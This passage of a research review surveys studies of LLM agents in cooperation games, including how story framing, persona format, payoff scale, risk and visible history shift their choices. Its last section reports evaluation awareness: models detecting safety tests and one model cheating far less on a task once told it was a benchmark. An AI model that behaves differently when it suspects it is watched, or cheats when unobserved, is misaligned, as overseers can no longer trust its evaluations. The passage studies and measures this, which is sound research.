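The differences add up to 0.6, so the distance is half that, 0.3. Any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on predictions and choices can differ by at most 0.3 between the two formulas. The formula from other descriptions is right seven times out of ten and the target's own formula eight times, a difference of 0.1. The difference reaches 0.3 for how often they predict cooperation, eight times out of ten against five.

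The distance averaged 0.349 for four small and mid-sized models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1). It was 0.052 for lotteries and about 0.2 for matrix games and for the guessing game. Portability was worst in the games that researchers use to measure generosity, cooperation and trust, where the distance was 0.464 for public goods, 0.480 for the ultimatum game and 0.525 for the dictator and trust games.

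The average distance of 0.349 makes the formulas look more different than their prediction errors do. Formulas from other descriptions predicted choices nearly as well as the target's own. The average gap in log error was 0.030 when the models answered directly and 0.010 when they reasoned in writing first, or about 3% and 1% if the logarithms are natural. The distance calculation also sorts predictions into as many as 20 bins, so two formulas that differ slightly but consistently can count as far apart. Even a formula that transferred perfectly would show some distance, because samples of choices vary by chance. More flexible formulas gave larger distances, up to 0.611. Dong and colleagues suggest that these formulas pick up differences that the linear one misses, but they may also pick up more noise.

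A simpler check by Dong and colleagues supports the main finding. They added which description the model was given to a formula that predicts its choices. This raised the share of variation explained by 7.6 percentage points when the models answered directly and by 3.4 points when they reasoned first. In matrix games, the increases were 18.4 and 1.7 points.

Written reasoning thus helped most where the payoffs were most explicit. It cut the distance in matrix games by about 80%, from roughly 0.33 to 0.07, although Gemma alone accounts for more than half of that average drop. In the ultimatum game it raised the distance by 21%, and by 74% for GPT-4.1-nano. What the models wrote about may partly explain the difference. In matrix games they wrote mostly about strategy and equilibrium, while in the ultimatum game they wrote mostly about fairness, which a story can easily influence. This can't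 be the whole explanation, because they wrote about fairness even more often in the public goods game, where reasoning reduced the distance by 13.5%.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a distance of just 0.049 in matrix games and picked a move consistent with a Nash equilibrium 99.5% of the time. Dong and colleagues ran it only on matrix games, lotteries and the guessing game, so it is still unknown whether reasoning models are also consistent in the four social games, where the other models did worst.

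A model's score on a bare matrix is thus a fairly reliable guide to its choices under another prompt that states the payoffs and gives it room to reason. The score is much less reliable for a public goods or trust problem presented as a story. Even these stories stated the payoffs, so an agent that must work out the value of its options itself faces a bigger change than any in the experiment.

Dong and colleagues also argue that a model whose choices vary with z cannot be fully aligned with a user who cares only about x and for whom one response is best. That follows from their definitions, but real users may care about z. Most people would want an assistant to treat a friend and a business rival differently even when the sums are the same. People also respond to such cues. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the game's name suggested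 a community or a market.

### Cover stories and persona formats

Lorè and Heydari (2024) provided early evidence of the same effect in language models. They embedded four games in five stories and ran each combination 300 times with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later compared two of those stories, one about a meeting between chief executives and the other about a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. They read the cooperation rates off the published charts instead of running the models themselves, so the figures are approximate.

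In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business story and cooperated about 99% of the time in the friends story. Llama 2's cooperation rate rose from 3% to 91%, and GPT-3.5's from 9% to 32%. The friends story raised cooperation by about 44 percentage points on average across all models and games. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report a rise of 31 points because they shrank every effect by 30% as a stress test.

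In the business story, GPT-4 cooperated in 82% of stag hunts and in every round of "prisoner's delight", a game in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. So it defected where defection paid and mostly cooperated where cooperation could pay. In the friends story, it cooperated at least 98% of the time in all four games. A researcher who used only the business story would have concluded that GPT-4 responds closely to incentives, but the friends story shows hardly any sign of this.

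GPT-3.5 moved least between the two stories, but only because it rarely cooperated in either. Consistency is not a sign of skill.

These models are long obsolete, but newer ones can be at least as sensitive to smaller changes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, both from a team at the University of Southern California, describe a robustness audit, which tests whether a result survives small changes in set-up. The researchers told each model that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximize its payoff. They put this description in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, keeping the meaning the same. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list.

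They also reworded the instructions, for example calling the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and changed the layout of the game's history. For each kind of change, the table shows the largest difference it made to cooperation, in percentage points, when a model played a copy of itself.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
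| Wording of the instructions | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (n.s.) | 8.8 |
| Layout of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) | 1.0 (n.s.) |

Entries marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* reports a persona effect of only about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2, so the effect's exact size is uncertain, but both papers find it far smaller than for the other three models. An audit of DeepSeek alone would have suggested that format hardly matters.

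The effect of format also depends on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, switching from the paragraph to the list changed its cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 points in self-play. This makes sense because in self-play, a format that makes a model readier to defect does the same to its partner, and each reacts to the other. Self-play also amplified the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by about 9 points for DeepSeek. A company that tests an agent only against scripted partners could therefore badly misjudge how much a small edit to its instructions will matter when the agent deals with other agents.

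The persona's format is the most worrying change so far for a forecaster. Researchers know that a story about friends may encourage cooperation, but few would think to report whether they wrote the persona in bullet points.

### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change a game's incentives, but changing one payoff alone can. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. They multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. They also had three players decide whether to put 10 units into a common pot, which grew by a factor of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before the players shared it equally. A contributor gets back a third of the enlarged contribution, so a player who gives 10 units loses 6.3 units at the lowest factor and only 0.3 at the highest. A model therefore has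 a reason to give more at 2.9, because it loses less by giving, but it has no such reason to cooperate more when every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is ten times larger.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, then tested the effect of multiplying payoffs in a larger experiment. In their game, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator received 10. They multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played copies of themselves for ten rounds, in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten factors.

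| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest values would be positive even if scale had no effect, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. The shuffled data almost never produced gaps as large as the observed ones. The effect is modest for Claude and Qwen, so ignoring scale would make forecasts only slightly less accurate for those two, but much less accurate for Grok.

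Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the numbers grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. The average across all five models has a range of only 15.4 points, smaller than the range for three of the individual models, so reporting only the average would understate how much those models' cooperation varied.

The models' behavior changed most at the smallest payoff scales. At the original payoffs and above, Han and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models. Most published games use whole numbers, so they may be less affected. But an agent that bargains over fractions of a cent would be using the kind of small numbers that changed the models' behavior most.

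The scale of the penalties also changed how models responded to instructions. Each model's prompt included either the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more with the selfish line. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini reversed and cooperated over 20 points more with the cooperative line, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more with the selfish one, Qwen by 68 points. The wording may partly explain this, because the game is set in a police interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. That could explain why models cooperated more with the selfish line, but not why the effect depended on the size of the penalties.

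Han and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the effects of scale: the story and persona stay fixed while the penalties change, models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers, developers train their models in different ways, and the models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In people, stakes usually have modest effects, which are clearest when the sums are large compared with income, whereas in this experiment the smallest numbers had the largest effects.

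Sensitivity to scale also varied with the prompt's language. Within every model, the most sensitive language had about twice the range of the least sensitive one, and English was the most sensitive for four of the five models. The language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model, so no single adjustment can correct for language. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the model to maximize its reward, so a model that took both statements literally would seek the largest penalty. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five language versions as different prompts and draw no conclusions about culture.

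### Higher stakes in the story

Experimenters can also raise the stakes by describing a more serious situation. In *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (2024), Llama 2 and two other models of its time strongly preferred to cooperate when the stakes were low, but leaned toward self-interest when they were high. The high-stakes version involved using a life-support system when doing so could lead to someone else's death. This changes more than the size of the stakes because it also introduces survival, guilt and the question of whether a stranger would do the same.

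*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests 15 frontier models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on a simple game. The models reached the best outcome for the group in 61% of cases. They did worse in scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, where many reliably defected despite the consequences. Most models moved closer to the Nash equilibrium when the researchers added explicit payoffs to the stories, and then removed the stories and left only the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means more defection. A model's choices in a bare matrix may therefore understate how cooperative it will be in a story with the same structure.

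None of this shows what a model would do if the consequences were real rather than described in a prompt. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people played GPT-5.2 for real money, but that is different from giving an agent control of an account and varying the balance. Such a test would have to separate the effect of the stakes' size from the effect of whether the model believes they are real.

### Changing the risk of a shared loss

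A sensible player should have ignored the change in the payoff-scaling study, but should respond to changes in the risk in a shared-risk game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game of this kind, originally designed to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

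Reaching the target takes an average of 20 units per player, which leaves players with an average of 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, so expected earnings are 40(1 − p). Average earnings are equal in the two cases when p is one half. Below that, a group that cares only about average earnings should contribute nothing, and above it the group should contribute just enough to reach the target. Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium whenever p is below 1, so a player who expects the others to give nothing should give nothing too.

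Huynh and colleagues had each of five models play with copies of itself at 11 levels of risk. At every positive risk, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave about 20 units, while Grok 4.20 gave far more. At zero risk, when contributing could not protect anyone, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still gave about as much as it did at positive risk. Human groups in the original experiment, by contrast, reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

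The prompt may be one reason. It calls the pool a "climate account" and says that the group "must" reach the target, but it never tells the players what their goal is, so a model could reasonably take reaching the target as its instruction. Neutral wording alone changed little, but when Huynh and colleagues also told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell sharply for three of the four models that had been giving. The table shows the average number of units each player gave.

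| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Original prompt, 10% and 90% risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

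Even with a stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its fair share at high risk. Claude and Gemini changed how much they gave between no risk and some risk, but not between 10% and 90%. A very cautious player might do the same, since a disaster leaves it with nothing. But caution can't explain why Grok contributed at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which plan would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, yet they kept giving the same amount under the original prompt.

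Four of these models also took part in the payoff-scaling study, and comparing the results makes it harder to read their scores as responses to incentives. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation rate changed by up to 19 points when the penalties were multiplied, which should have had no effect. The same model contributed 20 units whether the risk was 10% or 90%, a difference that should have mattered a great deal. The games and prompts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it means that a model that doesn't change its choices in one game isn't necessarily stable in general.

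The study also shows that average contributions can be a poor predictor of whether a group succeeds. In the original condition, Qwen gave an average of 18.4 units, 8% less than Gemini's 20.0, but its groups reached the target in only 2% of games, while Gemini's reached it in all of them. Qwen typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left its groups about 12 units short.

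A single player can make a mixed group fail in the same way. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude players gave slightly more than they needed to, so their groups could make up the shortfall. That excess was wasted when Claude played only with copies of itself, but it helped in mixed groups, so which model is better for the group depends on who the other players are.

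The models also did not adjust fully when Huynh and colleagues replaced the other five players with simple programs. With partners who never contributed, Qwen and Grok each gave more than 11 units after reaching the target had become mathematically impossible. The prompt showed every past contribution but not the running total, so poor arithmetic could explain some of this giving.

### How much of the past a model sees

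The amount of history included in a prompt can have very large effects, although the layout of that history had small effects in the robustness audit. In *The Memory Curse*, seven open-weight models played copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The prompt showed between 0 and 80 past rounds. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum and whoever claims less gets a bonus.

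Players who can't see past rounds can't reward or punish each other, so a self-interested player should defect. One visible round is enough for tit-for-tat. Seeing more rounds allows other forms of punishment and gives no new reason to defect, so in standard theory a longer memory should support at least as much cooperation. The table shows cooperation rates in percent with 0, 2 and 80 visible rounds.

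| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: 0 | 2 | 80 | Public goods: 0 | 2 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 54.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 82.6 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 65.6 | 74.9 | 50.3 |
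| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.2 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 20.6 | 4.2 | 43.5 | 5.2 |

Cooperation rose in every row when the history increased from zero to two rounds, as theory would suggest, but often fell again when it increased from two rounds to 80. Across all four games, the paper reports this decline in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

The prisoner's dilemma, the most common source game, is the worst of the four for detecting this. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in it at every history length from one round up. In the public goods game, cooperation declined in five of the seven. GPT-OSS-120B is the most extreme case. With 80 rounds visible, it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and almost never did in the public goods game.

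The number of visible rounds also changed the models' rankings. GPT-OSS-120B was the fourth most cooperative of the seven models in the public goods game with two visible rounds, but the least cooperative with 80. The two Llama and Qwen models at the top kept their places, so a forecaster could have identified the most cooperative models but not the order of the rest.

In the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause of the drop in cooperation. The more real rounds they put back, the smaller the recovery. An early defection seems to do lasting damage because it stays in the prompt, along with any retaliation that follows, whereas it soon drops out when the model is shown only two rounds.

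When two players had memories of different lengths, the one with the longer memory cooperated less. In the trust game, a Llama-4-Scout player that was shown 80 past rounds cooperated 28 points less than its partner, which was shown two. A company that gives its agent a complete log of past dealings might therefore make the agent less cooperative, even if the other side's agent has not changed.

Written reasoning generally made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but cooperated only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. This is an extreme case, because the paper selected the game with the biggest effect for each model. In the other three games, the same model cooperated fully even with reasoning. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning made choices in matrix games more consistent, but this result shows that it can also make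 a model more sensitive to what happened in earlier rounds, even if it makes the model less sensitive to the story around the game.

The researchers also examined what the models wrote and found that those that kept cooperating used more words about the future. As histories grew longer, models wrote less about trust and mutual benefit but about as much about risk and betrayal. Word counts are weak evidence of a cause, so the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. However, 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have simply learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

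*The Memory Curse* cites a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which a very long memory also reduced cooperation among people. In Fontana and colleagues' games, however, a longer history made Llama 2 more cooperative toward an opponent that always defected. The effect of a longer memory depends on the model, the game and what is in the record, and a score from a ten-round game can't show what an agent will do with a record of 80 rounds.

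## Calculation, disposition and test recognition as causes of cooperation

Whether a model's cooperation carries over to a new setting depends on what caused it. Suppose two models cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, one because it failed to account for the higher payoff from defecting, and the other because it calculated that its partner would retaliate. Their scores are identical, but the first might defect if the payoffs were stated more clearly, and the second might defect if its partner couldn't retaliate.

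A model might cooperate because it fails to see the gain from defecting, calculates that cooperating will bring a higher payoff, is disposed to be fair, or recognizes a famous game or a test and acts accordingly. Several of these causes can contribute to one choice, but they would lead to different responses when the setting changes.

| Cause of cooperation | What should end it | What it should survive |
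|---|---|---|
| Not seeing the gain from defecting | More reasoning, or a clear statement of what defecting pays | A last round, or a partner that can't retaliate |
| Calculating that cooperation pays | A last round, or a partner that can't retaliate | More reasoning, or a new story with the same payoffs |
| A disposition to be fair | An unfair partner, or an order to care only about points | More reasoning, or a last round |
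| Recognizing a famous game or a test | A disguised game, or consequences that seem real | New payoffs that leave the game recognizable |

### Failing to see the gain from defecting

If a model cooperates only because it hasn't noticed that defecting pays more, longer reasoning should make it defect. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game with four players, in which a contributor gets back half of what it gives. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop came with the first five or six steps. Having it reconsider its initial answer cut cooperation by 58%.

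GPT-4o may have overlooked the gain from keeping its endowment, but the extra steps may also have changed its goal. It wrote the steps itself, and in the paper's example the last of five was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A cleaner experiment would ask the model which choice earns more before letting it choose. In Huynh and colleagues' shared-risk game, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could mostly identify which plan would earn more but still gave needlessly, so oversight probably doesn't explain their generosity.

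Li and Shirado also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers, running each game 100 times.

| Model | Share given away, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
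| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but in the prisoner's dilemma the gap was 93 percentage points for Gemini and only four for Claude. Knowing whether a model reasons would not have helped much in predicting its cooperation, because Claude with extended thinking cooperated in 96 of 100 dilemmas, while DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, cooperated in three.

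A reasoning model can also change how its partners behave. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on and o1 cooperated more, and overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, so a company that measured only its own agent's earnings would prefer o1 even though it made the group poorer.

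*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in a game that also lets players enforce cooperation. The game is adapted from a 2006 experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues ran with people. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two institutions, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its institution's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and the members share it equally. Members of the sanctioning institution can then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either adds one token to another member's payoff or takes away three. The other institution has no rewards or punishments.

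If all seven agents join the same institution, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if all contribute everything and 40 if none contribute. The agents saw the last five rounds but could not talk, and the researchers reshuffled the labels on the other agents every round, so no agent could build a reputation. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

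| Players | Contribution (of 20) | Joined sanctioning institution | Gave 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
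| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four types of behavior. The four ordinary models were "increasingly cooperative". Among the reasoning models, o1-mini was "increasingly defecting" and ended up contributing nothing. o3-mini at low and medium effort hardly changed, typically giving about 10 tokens whatever the others did. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were "unstable", swinging between cooperation and defection, but the budget allowed only one run of each, compared with five for the rest, so this type is based on only two games. Llama and o1-mini kept their patterns when the researchers changed the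 game's parameters and retold it as a story.

The groups that contributed the most did not earn the most. GPT-4o contributed five fewer tokens than Llama but never punished, and had the highest payoff. o3-mini at high effort contributed more than any other reasoning model, yet it earned less than a group would if nobody contributed, because punishment destroyed so many tokens.

The researchers had GPT-4o classify the agents' reasons for their choices. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common in the increasingly cooperative models' answers than in o1-mini's, while o1-mini appealed more often to the Nash equilibrium and to free-riding. But a cooperative argument can still contain a mistake. Llama, for example, explains that giving all 20 tokens will "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a full group of seven, Llama loses about 0.77 of each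 token it gives, before any rewards. Llama also hoped that others would reward it, which is a legitimate calculation. The study can't show whether Llama would have kept giving if someone had corrected its arithmetic.

Some evidence also goes against the idea that reasoning makes models less cooperative. The model o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although its payoffs fell. Claude 3.7 barely changed, and in a later comparison of 41 models, thinking variants were no less cooperative than the others. Both 2025 papers mostly compared different models, which may differ in many ways besides reasoning. If reasoning mainly helps a model follow its incentives, it should lower cooperation in a one-shot dilemma and might raise it where cooperating increases the model's payoff.

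### Calculating that cooperation pays

A model that cooperates by calculation should stop when the benefit disappears and start again when it returns. One way to test this is to vary the chance of another round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated a human experiment with six models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Mutual cooperation paid 65, mutual defection 35, and defecting against a cooperator 100, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 35/65, or about 54%. In the human experiment, cooperation rose from 9% with no chance of another round to 27% at a 50% chance and 38% at 75%. When people knew the game would last one, two or four rounds, the same as the expected lengths of the open-ended games, they cooperated 10%, 10% and 21% of the time, so they were responding to the open end as well as to the number of rounds.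 The models also cooperated more when they might meet again, but they adjusted less than people did.

A newer experiment, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), gave models a different reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was "X% similar" to theirs, with X between 0 and 100, and instructed each model to maximize its own points. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator 0.

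If the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2s on average. Defecting is worth 1, since the partner defects either way. Cooperating is better when s is above 0.5.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory supports it, because it treats a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice, and the model's choice can't affect its partner's, so on this view defection remains better however similar the two players are.

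Without a similarity score, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, following the causal argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, and GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level. Each rate comes from only ten samples.

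Another model checked the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important for every model in every condition. As similarity rose, the models relied more on "superrationality", the idea that players in the same position will reach the same decision, which appeared in up to 96% of answers. They rarely mentioned the total welfare of both players. This suggests that most of the cooperation in this experiment came from calculation, but it doesn't show that the models lack other motives, since the prompt told them to maximize their own points.

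Changes in the payoffs support this reading. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to what a player gains from a cooperative partner, the break-even similarity fell from 50% to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. The researchers also varied Gemini's reasoning effort. At low effort, it moved gradually from defection to cooperation as similarity rose. At high effort, it switched sharply close to the 50% break-even point, so more reasoning reduced cooperation below that point and increased it above.

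The calculation was fragile in other ways. When the prompt said how different the two agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, even though "20% different" means the same as "80% similar". Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the prompt said they came from coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence about a partner's strategy.

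The calculation also did not carry over reliably to a three-player game. In the study's public goods game, each contributed unit returned half a unit to each of the three players. If each of the other two joins in with probability s, contributing a unit is worth 0.5 + s on average and keeping it is worth 1, so the break-even point is again 50%. Yet DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%. Even when a model's stated reasons fit its choices in the prisoner's dilemma, they may not predict its choices in a slightly larger game with the same threshold.

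### A disposition to be fair

A fair-minded model should cooperate even when it knows that defecting pays more and nobody can respond. The best test would give the model no goal, have it work out the payoffs correctly, and then let it make a single choice with an unfamiliar partner. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round of Affonso's games and Claude 3.7's cooperation after extended thinking are consistent with fair-mindedness, but neither experiment met all these conditions.

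A goal stated in the prompt can override a model's disposition to cooperate. In the shared-risk game, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped giving at zero risk once the prompt said that only its own payoff mattered. An operator who tells a purchasing agent to get the lowest price is giving a similar instruction, so a cooperation rate measured with no goal in the prompt may be a poor predictor of how much that agent cooperates.

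A general trait of fairness should appear across different games. Li and Shirado cite earlier research finding that people are reasonably consistent across cooperation games and that their choices correlate with how they treat others in real life. The DeepSeek models they tested appear less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49% in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3% of prisoner's dilemmas. It may have learned to split sums equally without any wider concern for the other player. DeepSeek-R1's choices fit neither self-interest nor general fairness. It never cooperated in the dilemma, yet in all 100 trials of another game it paid to punish a player who had treated someone else badly.

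### Recognizing a famous game or a test

The prisoner's dilemma appears throughout models' training text, so a model might repeat a textbook answer instead of working one out. If so, it should keep giving that answer when the payoffs change, but might stop when an unfamiliar story hides the game. When Kundu and colleagues replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes, the models usually filled in the standard prisoner's dilemma numbers and reasoned from those, a direct sign that they recognized the game. But when the prompt gave unusual payoffs, several models adjusted to them, so recognizing the game did not stop them from calculating.

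A model can suspect that it is being tested even in a game it has never seen. It might then choose whatever it thinks the tester wants, and behave differently once the consequences seem real. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model mentioned a test in only 2.3% of interactions, so counting such mentions would miss most cases.

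A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that such cases appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic published little about how the behavior changed.

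The ability to detect tests is also spreading. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were both tested in the similarity study, can detect evaluations. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

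Two experiments in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) suggest how to measure the effect of test recognition. Adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task.

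*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks with warnings and restrictions. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This may fit the Fable result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so a model that recognizes a test does not always make itself look better.

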